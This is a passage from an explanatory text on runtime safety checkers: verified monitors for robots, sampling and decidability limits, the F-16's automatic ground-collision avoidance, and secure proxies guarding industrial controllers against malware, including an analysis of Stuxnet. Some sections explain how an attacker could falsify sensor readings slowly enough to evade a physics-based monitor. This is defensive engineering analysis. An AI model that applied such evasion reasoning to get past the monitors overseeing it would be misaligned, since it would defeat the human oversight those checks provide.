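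A model monitor can still detect a problem too late. Suppose the rear car's brakes have worn and deliver 5 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² in the model. The car travels at 25 m/s with a 40 m gap to the front car, within the limit of 25.9 m/s. As long as neither car brakes, the rear car behaves exactly as the model predicts. If the front car then brakes at 6 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 46 m. The monitor can detect the weak brakes once the rear car starts to slow down, but by then the car is already outside the recoverable set. A prediction monitor avoids this if its stated amount of deviation includes brakes that weak, but it must then impose a lower speed limit from the start.

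Sensor errors need a similar allowance. Mitsch and Platzer show how to include bounds on sensor error, clock drift and actuator disturbance in the model, so that ordinary inaccuracy doesn't trigger the fallback. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors do not reveal the whole state.

### From a proof to a robot

A proof about real numbers does not automatically apply to a program, because computers round numbers. Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy, a chain of tools that carries the guarantee from the model to the machine code. The program stores each value as an interval certain to contain the true number, so comparing two values can give true, false or unknown. If the controller monitor's result is unknown, the program rejects the command and uses the fallback; if the plant monitor's is unknown, it raises an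 alarm. A compiler that has been proved correct then translates the program into machine code.

The guarantee holds only if the sensors report correctly, the solver that settled the arithmetic steps in the proofs is sound, and the unverified controller cannot write to the checker's memory.

Bohrer's team tested the result on a small commercial robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and a laser distance sensor accurate to within 3 cm. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the sensor's software was slow. At top speed and the longest cycle, the condition d ≥ εV requires 5.5 cm of free space. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight at it.

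One of the two test controllers slowed down correctly and never triggered the fallback. The other deliberately jumped to top speed near the obstacle. The controller monitor rejected that command, and the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and stopped the robot about 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped in time when the researchers moved the obstacle towards it, and followed the obstacle when they moved it away. Small disturbances did not cause false alarms. The tests show that the checker isn't too slow or too cautious to be useful on cheap hardware, though a robot moving at walking pace or slower, which can stop within 2.5 cm, is a much easier case than a car.

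If the plant monitor fails, the guarantee ends. The program leaves its control loop for ordinary code, which may try to stop the robot but has not been proved safe. Bohrer and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because no fallback is provably safe once the physical assumptions have failed. An obstacle that moves towards the robot breaks those assumptions. If it is 6 cm away and approaches at 25 cm/s, the controller monitor permits the robot to drive at top speed. The next reading may come 0.1 seconds later, and the two meet after 0.12 seconds. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page, mentions later work that aims to make such execution more robust and to cover more models.

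### Between two samples

The plant monitor checks the physical system only when a reading arrives. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the resulting delay with a simulated water tank whose controller runs every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor catches an unsafe command before it takes effect. At 12 seconds, water begins to flow in slightly faster than the model allows, but the model monitor doesn't detect this until 14 seconds. The fallback still prevents an overflow because the extra flow is small.

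A violation can also begin and end between two readings. Suppose the gap must stay above 10 m, and a checker reads 12 m twice, 1 second apart. If the checker has no limit on how fast the gap can change, it cannot rule out a violation of any size between the readings. If the gap can change by at most 20 m/s, it may have fallen as low as 2 m and recovered.

A limit on acceleration gives a much tighter bound. If each car can accelerate or brake at up to 6 m/s², their relative speed changes at a rate of at most A = 12 m/s². Over an interval T that begins and ends with the same gap, the gap can dip by at most AT²/8, which is 1.5 m for readings 1 second apart. The gap therefore never fell below 10.5 m, so the requirement held throughout. With readings 2 seconds apart, the possible dip is 6 m, and the checker can no longer confirm that the requirement held.

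Mitsch and Platzer cite a general result behind this, that measurements at separate moments are not enough on their own to determine which states a continuous system passes through. Approximating those states with a known error requires a known limit on how fast the quantities change. The measurements cannot provide that limit, so it has to come from a model.

The cruise-control enforcer of Sarwar and colleagues can issue commands between samples, but it must rely on readings from the last sample. It timed its command for 5.22 seconds using the readings at 5 seconds and assuming that the front car would hold its speed. If the front car had braked at 6 m/s² just after those readings, then by the next sample it would have been 3 m closer and 6 m/s slower than predicted. To allow for this, an enforcer must include the sampling interval in the response time, as in the RSS formula.

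### When the checker cannot calculate the answer

A checker must also be able to determine whether a proposed command can lead out of the recoverable set. For two cars with constant acceleration, it can do this by solving a quadratic equation. But no algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether the system can reach a given state, even with a perfect model.

Sarwar and colleagues therefore restrict their method to three classes of automata for which algorithms exist. The first is timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks. The second is initialised rectangular automata, in which each variable changes at a rate between fixed limits and resets when those limits change. In the third, each variable either never falls in any mode or never rises in any mode, and the checker looks only a limited time ahead.

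The car in the paper's own example fits none of these classes as they are usually defined, because the gap changes at a rate that depends on another variable, the speed. The example still works because the enforcer only has to compute the motion 1 second ahead from one measured state, using equations that have a simple solution, rather than solve the general problem.

Mitsch and Platzer prove a similar result for ModelPlex. An algorithm can always derive the monitors if the model repeats a simple cycle of control and motion, its equations of motion have solutions that the prover can handle, and any disturbance stays constant within fixed bounds. The equations in their model of an obstacle-avoiding robot have no such solutions. They could still derive a controller monitor with 108 operators, because that monitor checks only the choice of command and doesn't use the equations of motion.

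For a more complicated machine, an engineer can replace the exact calculation with a cautious estimate. If the checker always overestimates where the machine might go, it sometimes brakes unnecessarily but never misses a state outside the recoverable set. The equal-braking limit for the two cars is such an estimate when the front car holds its speed instead of braking. With 40 m to spare, it lowers the rear car's permitted speed by about 10 m/s.

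## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a checker that relies on a different kind of cautious estimate. It repeatedly tests one recovery manoeuvre, rather than working out every way the aircraft could still miss the ground, and takes control when that manoeuvre is about to stop working.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the US Air Force, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes (*Auto GCAS*). Earlier systems were monitors that only warned the pilot, and an unconscious pilot cannot act on a warning. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic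 Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, reports that despite warnings and better training, the rate of these crashes among US military fighters had shown no statistically significant change in 40 years.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 (roughly 5,200 to 2,400 m) in less than 10 seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

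### How the system works

Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, slides by the manager of NASA's test project, sets out the calculation. In outline, the system repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It estimates the aircraft's position, speed and orientation.
2. It scans a stored map of ground elevations around the path ahead. It sorts the map points into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band, which gives a simple profile of the terrain.
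3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction covers a short delay, a roll to wings-level, a 5-g pull-up and a straight climb. It takes account of the aircraft's mass, the stores it is carrying and the thrust available.
4. It compares that path with the terrain profile, allowing a margin for errors.
5. If the path touches the profile, and the system's checks on its own data find no fault, the autopilot flies the recovery. The pilot gets control back when the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

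At low speed the wings cannot produce a 5-g pull, so the system plans for whatever pull is available, down to 2 g. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as intervention approaches. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the pilot can end a recovery at any time, so the system is an enforcer that its user can overrule.

### What the checker has to know

The outcome property is that the aircraft never hits the ground. As with the two cars, no checker can block the impact itself, so Auto GCAS tries to keep a stricter property true. At every moment, the aircraft's state x must satisfy

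`∀t ≥ 0: altitude(x, t) ≥ terrain(x, t) + buffer`

where altitude(x, t) is the aircraft's predicted altitude t seconds after a recovery begins in state x, and terrain(x, t) is the height of the ground beneath it at that time. In practice the system checks only a limited distance ahead. Suplisson puts the length of an activation at less than 10 seconds.

The aircraft model supplies the first function and the terrain map supplies the second. The position estimate determines which part of the map to use, so even a perfect map does not help if that estimate is wrong. The record of the pilot's commands does not contain the model, the map or the position estimate.

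The formula doesn't include the pilot's intentions, because the autopilot is flying once the recovery begins. The pilot's actions matter only until the next check and during the short delay before the autopilot responds. The prediction covers that delay by assuming the aircraft continues its present motion, and the buffer must allow for any sudden push on the stick. Unlike the safe-distance rule for cars, the formula also needs no assumption about what another driver will do.

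The F-22 has a version that does not need a terrain map. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the pilot sets a minimum altitude, and the software treats it as an artificial floor. However, a single floor that clears the mountains also rules out flying low in the valleys between them.

### One manoeuvre instead of all of them

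Any state that passes the F-16's test is in the recoverable set, because the recovery manoeuvre is an available sequence of commands that avoids the ground. Once the recovery starts, each later state also passes the test, because the rest of the planned path avoids the ground too.

Some recoverable states fail the test. For example, an aircraft heading for a cliff may be too close to climb over it but still able to turn away. The checker would have to search every combination of turns, climbs and throttle settings to find every recoverable state, but it can test one manoeuvre by simulating a single path a few seconds long. Hobbs and colleagues recommend testing a single backup manoeuvre when the set of safe states is hard to define but a suitable manoeuvre is known.

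Testing only a pull-up loses little on the F-16, because the aircraft climbs so well that pulling up is nearly always a good escape. A transport aircraft might have to start climbing miles before a mountain that it could easily fly around, so a checker that tested only the pull-up would take over from a pilot who was about to turn. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, therefore recommends at least three manoeuvres for slower aircraft: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The checker can wait to take over until the last of them is about to fail. Each extra manoeuvre requires one more simulation and can only enlarge the set of states that pass.

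Suplisson calculated the best escape path for each situation. In simulations of heavy aircraft, this method could start the escape later or manoeuvre more gently than a system with five fixed manoeuvres. But in the aircraft model, the controls could change instantly, and Suplisson did not try to show that the calculation could run on board in real time.

### The Simplex design

Auto GCAS resembles the Simplex design, in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complicated one that has not been fully verified. A monitor leaves the complicated controller in charge while the backup could still rescue the machine, and switches to the backup just before a rescue becomes impossible. Engineers must verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that they don't have to repeat that work when the complicated controller changes. In the F-16, the complicated controller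 is the pilot, who can't be verified.

An alternative to a sudden 5-g pull is to adjust the pilot's commands smoothly as the aircraft nears the boundary of the safe set. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flying one such method, control barrier functions, on a research F-16. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that a pilot may consider a gentle recovery unnecessary, because the pilot could have waited and pulled harder.

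### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The developers ranked their requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

"Do no harm" means that the system acts only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. For example, if it cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing, because a pull-up from an inverted position could fly the aircraft into the ground. The VeriPhy robot did the opposite and used its fallback whenever the controller monitor's result was uncertain, which suited a robot whose fallback was to stop.

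The second requirement takes priority over the third because pilots can switch the system off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that their trust depended mainly on the absence of false alarms. In the terms used for the pacemaker's enforcer, Auto GCAS puts transparency before soundness, so it will fail to prevent some crashes.

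Its test of interference is also stricter than the formal definition of transparency. A recovery is a "nuisance" if it begins while an alert pilot would still be content to wait. To find out when pilots stop being content to wait, the Air Force ran flight tests from January to October 1997. Pilots flew towards the ground and triggered an automatic recovery at the lowest altitude they found comfortable, then rated their anxiety. They repeated the runs at progressively lower altitudes.

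Suplisson reports that the dividing line came at 1.5 seconds of "time available", the time left before the planned recovery would no longer clear the terrain. The designers set the F-16's system to act only when less than that remains. It must therefore begin its manoeuvre in the last 1.5 seconds in which the manoeuvre still works, and those 1.5 seconds must also cover every error in the model, the map and the position estimate.

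### How much altitude a recovery takes

Suppose an aircraft dives at a steady 200 m/s towards flat ground. It takes 1 second to respond and roll upright, during which the dive continues, and then pulls at 5 g until it is level. A pull of n times gravity reduces the dive angle γ at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/V, where V is the speed and g is gravitational acceleration. The altitude lost during the pull is then

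`(V²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))`

These are simplified figures for illustration, without a terrain buffer:

| | 10° dive | 45° dive |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of descent | 35 m/s | 141 m/s |
| Altitude lost before the pull | 35 m | 141 m |
| Altitude lost during the pull | 15 m | 288 m |
| Lowest altitude at which recovery works | 50 m | 430 m |
| Altitude 1.5 seconds earlier | 102 m | 642 m |

In the 45° dive, the system must begin the recovery between 642 and 430 m. Starting at the top of that range leaves 212 m for errors. If the aircraft pulls only 4 g, the pull takes another 92 m. If the roll takes half a second longer than predicted, the aircraft loses another 71 m. The ground might also be 30 m higher than the map shows. Together these errors use up about 190 m, so the aircraft just misses the ground. If it pulls only 3 g, the pull alone takes an extra 269 m and the aircraft crashes.

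Starting at 430 m would give the pilot the most freedom, but any of these errors would be fatal. A 900 m start would leave enough room for all of them, but pilots who dive steeply on purpose would soon switch the system off.

The shallow dive leaves only 52 m for errors, so the same 30 m map error uses more than half of it. A larger buffer would make the system intervene before the 1.5-second line. The engineers therefore had to reduce the errors, and Skoog lists measuring those from navigation, terrain data and the autopilot as the first aim of the flight tests.

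The example also shows why the developers measured the limit in seconds. An altitude limit that suited the 45° dive would prevent all low flying, but a limit of 1.5 seconds can work for both dives.

### Flight tests and false activations

Before the tests that Skoog describes, the Air Force had spent 22 years developing collision avoidance on an experimental F-16, with over 2,500 automatic recoveries. In 1995 the system saved that aircraft.

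The new tests ran from 2009 to 2010, and engineers simulated every run first. Over smooth terrain, crews began with at least 4 seconds of reaction time, then reduced it to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if they became uncomfortable. The planned tests included vertical dives and inverted flight. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours, while Fabara reports more than 2,000. On the final flight, the aircraft flew low enough to kick up dust from the desert floor without a nuisance activation.

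The tested system was probably close to free of nuisance activations, but not completely. Suplisson describes it as nuisance-free, but Fabara reports that engineers later adjusted the path predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers, partly to make nuisance activations less likely. It is harder to judge how often false activations happen in ordinary service, because Lockheed Martin publishes a count of saves but not of unnecessary recoveries.

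### How many aircraft it has saved

The Air Force began using the system in late 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch repeated those numbers in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is also about to start fitting it to those two aircraft types.

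Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would have crashed without the system, which flight recorder data cannot confirm. The past accident rate offers a rough check. Suplisson lists 17 F-16s lost between 2000 and 2013 in crashes that Auto GCAS could have prevented, or about 1.2 a year. The official count is 12 saves in 12 years, or one a year, with the system on only part of the fleet. That count therefore looks plausible, and it probably includes few cases in which the pilot would have recovered anyway.

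Officials disagree about the F-22. Popular Science reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin only one:

- In June 2020, a disoriented pilot over Alaska rolled almost upside down and dived at about 600 mph. The software took over at 13,520 feet and levelled the aircraft about 2,600 feet above the ground. Both organisations count this case.
- In March 2021, a pilot searching for another aircraft dived towards the Pacific at some 800 mph. The software took over at 4,520 feet, and the aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water.
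- In December 2016, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled up unaided. The Safety Center counts this as a save because the pilot had not noticed the descent.

Lockheed Martin based its figure on a separate Defense Department analysis. The company could not run its usual analysis on the F-22 cases because it had too little data from the on-board software.

### Crashes it does not prevent

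The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision that had happened before. The FAA VAIL Project states that F-16s had no such accidents for at least eight years after the system's installation. F-16s still crash for other reasons.

In 2022, only about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had the system. Older F-16s have analogue flight-control computers, which need new digital cards to run it, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

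Mechanical and electrical failures are another cause of crashes. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports that investigators traced the crash to a partial loss of power. *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) describes a September 2026 crash that followed a possible bird strike. Auto GCAS predicts an aircraft's path assuming that its engine, sensors and controls all work. If one of them fails, the prediction may be wrong, or recovery may be impossible.

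Pilots could also create new risks by relying too much on the system. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect a rescue may fly more aggressively, using the converging arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can fly. The 1.5-second limit is based on the assumption that pilots fly as they did before they had the system.

Auto GCAS also has no information about other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions. It has developed a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, which it demonstrated in flight in 2017. A terrain map can be loaded before take-off, but the positions of other aircraft must be received continuously during the flight. The laboratory reported that the combined system was ready for service except that it lacked a suitable encrypted, high-speed data link between aircraft.

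## Pumps and valves under a compromised controller

Auto GCAS guards against pilots who have blacked out or lost track of the ground, not against attackers. In a water plant, an attacker may have taken over the controller itself. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) command the pumps and valves. These small industrial computers repeat a "scan cycle" of reading sensors, running a program and sending commands. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) notes that anyone with network or USB access to a PLC can usually change its program, and that thousands of PLCs are reachable from the internet. *MARS* (2026), a paper on detecting tampering inside PLCs, cites an August 2026 report by the US National Security Agency and others on active threats to these devices.

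### Where the proxy sits and what it trusts

Lanotte and colleagues place an enforcer, which they call a secure proxy, between each PLC and the plant. Sensor readings reach the proxy before the PLC. The proxy can pass or suppress the PLC's commands to pumps and valves, or insert commands of its own. It treats the PLC's messages to other PLCs in the same way.

The design accounts for malware that forges or drops commands, falsifies readings inside the PLC, sends false messages and coordinates several infected PLCs. It assumes the attacker cannot reach the proxy, which has no internet or USB connection, and cannot alter a reading inside the sensor or on its way to the proxy. It also assumes the malware never makes a scan cycle overrun its time limit, because an overrun shuts down the PLC and the attacker wants to keep control of the plant. An attacker who only wanted to stop the plant would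 have no reason to avoid an overrun.

The proxy is one more computer to protect, but Lanotte and colleagues argue that it has a much smaller job than the PLC. The PLC runs the whole process and needs network connections and upgrades, while the proxy only enforces fixed rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security*, an earlier version of the work by Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, adds that the proxy should be free of bugs. Nobody may reconfigure the proxy while it runs, so its rules have to come from the physics of the plant, not the PLC's program. Engineers can then rewrite that program without changing the proxy. If they install a faster pump, though, they may have to take the proxy out of service and change its rules.

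### Turning a rule into an enforcer

The rules are regular expressions, which describe sets of event sequences by joining single events in order, choosing between them and repeating them. The events are sensor readings, commands, messages, clock ticks and the end of a scan cycle. A local rule `p` describes what may happen over a fixed number of cycles, and `p*` requires the whole trace to be a series of stretches that each satisfy `p`. For example, a rule may require an "off" command in each of the next 100 cycles after a tank reads high.

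This is a restricted class of regular expressions. Danièle Beauquier and others had proved that an enforcer with finitely many states can enforce a regular property only if some automaton for that property has an accepting state on every loop. Otherwise the enforcer might have to hold back an unlimited number of events while waiting for the rule to be satisfied. The rules for PLCs meet this condition because their automata reach an accepting state at the end of a scan cycle.

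An algorithm translates each rule into an enforcer. At any point, the rule allows certain events next, and the enforcer responds to the PLC as follows:

1. If the PLC produces an allowed event, the enforcer passes it.
2. If the PLC produces any other command, message or reading, the enforcer suppresses it.
3. If the PLC tries to end its cycle too early, the enforcer inserts allowed events until the cycle is complete, and then lets it end.

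Suppose a rule allows only the command "off" after a high reading, but malware sends "on" and ends the cycle. The enforcer suppresses "on" and inserts "off" before letting the cycle end. In the worst case, the enforcer has to supply a whole cycle's events itself, so Lanotte and colleagues assume that the PLC uses less than half of its time limit.

The enforcer is provably sound and transparent, in the sense used for the pacemaker's enforcer. Every cycle ends after finitely many events. The enforcer never causes a deadlock, provided the rule and the PLC's program begin each cycle with the same waiting time. These results hold when several PLCs, each with its own proxy, exchange messages.

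### Five attacks on a simulated plant

The test case was a simplified version of SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant used for security research. Two pumps supply tank 1, and a valve lets water flow from tank 1 through a filter into tank 2. The water then passes through a reverse osmosis unit. Water that is not clean enough collects in tank 3, and a third pump returns it to the filter. Each tank has its own PLC. The PLC for tank 2 cannot move the valve, so it sends requests to the PLC for tank 1.

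Lanotte and colleagues simulated the tanks on a laptop, ran the PLC programs on three Raspberry Pi computers, and built the proxies from three programmable chips. They then replaced the PLC programs with malicious versions.

| Attack | Rule that stopped it | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| PLC 1 drops the commands to close the valve, so tank 2 overflows | Every close request brings a close command in the same cycle | messages and commands |
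| PLC 2 subtracts 30 from tank 2's level and never asks for the valve to close | After tank 2 reads high, PLC 2 sends close requests for a set time | a level reading |
| PLC 1 opens and closes the valve rapidly to wear it out | No 10-second window contains both open and close commands | commands and a clock |
| PLC 2 alternates false high and low levels, so that its requests make the valve open and close rapidly | The same rule, enforced at PLC 1 | commands and a clock |
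| PLC 3 runs its pump when tank 3 is empty | After tank 3 reads low, the pump stays off for a set time | a level reading |

The first set of rules had one rule per tank: stop the supply pumps when tank 1 is high, request valve closure when tank 2 is high, and run the third pump when tank 3 is high. During the first attack the proxies enforced all three, but tank 2 still overflowed. PLC 2 kept requesting closure, but no rule required PLC 1 to close the valve. The soundness theorem covers only the written rules. After the researchers added the rule in the table, the proxy inserted the missing close commands. Stephen McLaughlin's earlier device, C², could suppress commands but not send its own, so it could not have stopped this attack.

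In the second attack, PLC 2's proxy was able to insert the missing close requests because it had received the true level before the malware subtracted 30. The third attack was hard to notice because tank 2's level stayed within its normal range while the valve was wearing out, so a level alarm would not have gone off.

The rules that stopped the first and third attacks may conflict if one proxy enforces both. If a close request arrives 5 seconds after an open command, the first rule requires an immediate close command, but the other may forbid it. The pacemaker's deadline and refractory period conflicted in the same way. The paper reports the two rules in separate experiments, so it doesn't show how a proxy would behave when enforcing both.

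The proxies ran at 1 MHz and added little delay to the PLCs, which completed between 100 and 1,000 cycles a second. Rules covering 1,000 cycles used up to 5% of a chip's resources, and rules covering 10,000 used 13%, because the enforcer has separate states for each cycle it counts. At 1,000 cycles a second, a one-hour rule would cover 3.6 million cycles, so an engineer would have to store the count as a number instead.

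### Rules that need no sensor

The rule against rapid valve switching is a command property. A minimum interval between pump starts, which protects the motor from overheating, is another. The proxy can enforce this interval by storing one timestamp, as with the infusion pump's lockout. A false tank level cannot affect the check, because the check doesn't use the level.

The 10-second rule is slightly weaker than a minimum interval because `p*` divides the trace into consecutive windows. The valve may receive an open command in the last cycle of one window and a close command a millisecond later, in the first cycle of the next. The dose counter that reset on the hour had the same weakness. The rule still limits the valve to one reversal per window, which is enough to prevent continuous chattering.

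"Tank 2 never overflows" is an outcome property, and commands alone are rarely enough to decide it. Suppose the tank is 100 cm deep and its supply pump raises the level by at most 0.5 cm a second. If someone has checked that the tank is empty, the proxy can allow 200 seconds of pumping without a sensor. After that, it can allow more only with evidence that water has left the tank, because the outflow depends on how much customers use.

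### Two tanks with the same record

A level sensor removes that limit, but only if its readings are close enough to the truth. Suppose the tank overflows above 100 cm and its outlet pump runs dry below 20 cm. The level rises while the supply pump runs and falls while it is off. Two such tanks have faulty sensors:

| | Tank A | Tank B |
|---|---|---|
| True level | 20 cm | 100 cm |
| Sensor error | 40 cm too high | 40 cm too low |
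| Reading | 60 cm | 60 cm |
| If the supply pump runs | safe | overflows |
| If the supply pump stays off | outlet pump runs dry | safe |

If both tanks have shown 60 cm and received the same commands, their records are identical. A checker that has only these records must give both tanks the same command, and either command is wrong for one of them. A faster processor or a cleverer program would not help, and choosing at random would only leave it to chance which tank fails. The checker needs another source of information, such as a second sensor or a person with a dipstick.

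The sensor errors could come from an attacker or a stuck float. A command that arrives with a proof of its safety has the same weakness if the proof relies on the sensor reading.

### A margin for sensor error

If an engineer can bound the error, the checker can allow for it. Let h be the true level, r the reading and ε the largest possible error, so that `|r − h| ≤ ε`. Let H be the upper limit, a the fastest rate at which the level can rise, τ the time between readings, and δ the time the pump takes to stop.

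As with the infusion pump's dose limit, the checker must allow for the flow during τ + δ, which may bring the level to `h + a(τ + δ)`. It doesn't know h, but it knows that h is at most r + ε. It should therefore let the pump run only while

`r + ε + a(τ + δ) ≤ H`

With an error of up to 3 cm, a rise of 0.5 cm a second, a reading every second and a pump that takes 1 second to stop, the margin is 4 cm, so the checker must stop the pump once the reading passes 96 cm. No smaller margin is safe. If the checker let the pump run at a reading of 96.5 cm, the true level could already be 99.5 cm, and it would reach 100.5 cm during the second before the next reading and the second the pump takes to stop.

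The lower limit L needs a similar margin. If b is the fastest rate at which the level can fall, and the pump also takes δ to start, the checker must run the pump whenever `r − ε − b(τ + δ) < L`. The two rules never give opposite orders if

`2ε + (a + b)(τ + δ) ≤ H − L`

With L at 20 cm and b also 0.5 cm a second, the left side is 8 cm and the right side is 80 cm, so the checker can satisfy the rules with 72 cm to spare. With errors of 40 cm, as in tanks A and B, the left side is 82 cm, which exceeds the right side, so the rules conflict.

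If malware subtracts 30 cm inside the sensor instead of inside the PLC, the tank overflows when the reading is only 70 cm, and the 4 cm margin is too small to prevent this. Lanotte and colleagues exclude this attack because the proxy would receive the false reading too. An engineer could set ε to 30 cm and stop the pump at 69 cm, but an attacker who knew this could subtract 50 cm. If a full tank can read as empty, ε is 100 cm and the condition for running the pump is never met. The checker can then rule out an overflow only by never filling the tank, so the outlet pump eventually runs dry.

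Checking readings against the physics of the tank makes the attack slower but does not prevent it. The water level cannot drop 30 cm in one second, so a checker with a model of the tank would detect a reading that did. But if the checker knows customer demand only to within 0.1 cm of water level per second, an attacker can make the reading fall behind the true level at that rate without contradicting the model. After 5 minutes, the reading is 30 cm too low.

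Lanotte and colleagues also warn that, with the proxies as tested, non-malicious noise could make a healthy PLC look compromised and trigger wrong corrections. They left better estimates of the plant's state and physics-based detection of tampered sensors to future work.

### When only some readings are false

The margin limits how far each reading may be from the truth. Another approach limits the number of false readings but lets each take any value. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) study this kind of limit in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, using a logic called EDMon. It extends linear temporal logic with operators for what a finite record determines and for what may have happened to that record on its way to the monitor. The channel to the monitor may lose an entry, duplicate one, swap two neighbouring entries, or corrupt an entry by replacing it with any other.

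Let B be a condition on a single entry, such as "the level is above 90 cm", and suppose the channel corrupts at most l entries. Ferguson and colleagues prove two results for any k of at least 1:

- If the received record shows B at least k + l times, B was true at least k times in the original.
- If the received record shows B fewer than k times, B was true fewer than k + l times in the original.

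They also prove that these are the weakest sufficient tests, meaning that any other sufficient test written in linear temporal logic triggers only when these do.

If up to two readings can be false, three high readings prove that the tank was high at least once. But a record with no high readings proves only that the tank was high for at most two of them. If even one reading can be false, such a record cannot prove on its own that the tank was never too full.

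An alarm that must never be false should therefore wait for the third high reading. An enforcer cannot wait for proof of danger, but it can use the limit on how fast the level rises. If at most l readings are ever false, at least one of the last l + 1 is genuine. Write r_i for the reading taken i checks ago. If that one is genuine, the level now is at most `r_i + ε + a·i·τ`. The enforcer doesn't know which reading to believe, so it uses the highest of these bounds and lets the pump run only while

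`max(r_0, r_1 + aτ, …, r_l + a·l·τ) + ε + a(τ + δ) ≤ H`

If the level is steady and two readings may be false, this increases the margin from 4 to 5 cm. A few false readings therefore require little extra margin, however large their errors, as long as the engineer knows there are only a few.

If the number of corruptions is unlimited, they can turn any finite record into any other record of the same length. If a property's "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts both survive any single corruption, they also survive any sequence of corruptions, so a verdict on one record must hold for every record of that length. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that such a property is true of every trace, false of every trace, or undecided forever, so an operator learns nothing by monitoring it. This is a version of a 2021 theorem by Sean Kauffman, Klaus Havelund and Sebastian Fischmeister, and the new paper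 also corrects several other statements in the 2021 paper.

Under the theorem, corruption can change any part of an entry, including the commands. But a proxy that relays every command to the pump has a reliable record of those commands, so it can still enforce the interval between pump starts even when every sensor reading is false.

A second channel can also help, even if it is faulty. Suppose one channel may swap one pair of neighbouring readings and another may corrupt one reading. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if both deliver the same sequence of distinct values, every value except the last is correct, which neither channel could establish alone.

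### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the malware that reprogrammed PLCs at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, both sent harmful commands and falsified readings. Its targets were frequency converter drives, which Symantec's *Stuxnet Breakthrough* describes as power supplies that control the speed of a motor through the frequency of their output. According to the security company's longer analysis, the *Stuxnet Dossier*, the malware first recorded about 13 days of normal operation between 807 and 1,210 Hz. It then changed the frequency for short periods, about 27 days apart. An independent checker that allowed only the normal range would have caught some of these changes:

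| Frequency set by Stuxnet | Would a limit of 807–1,210 Hz catch it? |
|---|---|
| 1,410 Hz | yes |
| 2 Hz | yes, but the limit needs an exception for normal starts and stops |
| 1,064 Hz | no, it is inside the range |

The upper limit on frequency matters most for the rotors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* calculates that 1,410 Hz would spin the wall of a Natanz centrifuge at 443 metres a second, about the highest speed its aluminium rotor could withstand. A checker can enforce that limit without measuring the rotor's speed, because the frequency is in the command. It would need a different rule to catch the change to 1,064 Hz, perhaps a limit on how quickly or how often the frequency may change.

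The malicious commands changed the drives' own settings, including their maximum frequency, so a limit stored in the drive would not have been independent of the PLC. The checker has to keep its limit where the PLC cannot overwrite it.

During the sabotage, Stuxnet played the recorded frequencies back to the operators' monitoring software, so a sabotaged plant looked the same on the screen as a healthy one. A checker that took its readings from that software could not have told them apart. The falsification happened between the PLC and the screen, so a proxy on the line to the drives would have received the real commands. In the design of Lanotte and colleagues, it would also have sent the drives' genuine readings to the operators.

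Stuxnet also blocked a piece of the PLC's original code that ran at regular intervals. The *Stuxnet Dossier* assumes that this code handled orderly shutdowns in an emergency. If so, operators who noticed something wrong could not have shut the system down safely, because the shutdown code ran on the same PLC that the malware controlled.

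## Driverless cars that stop in the road

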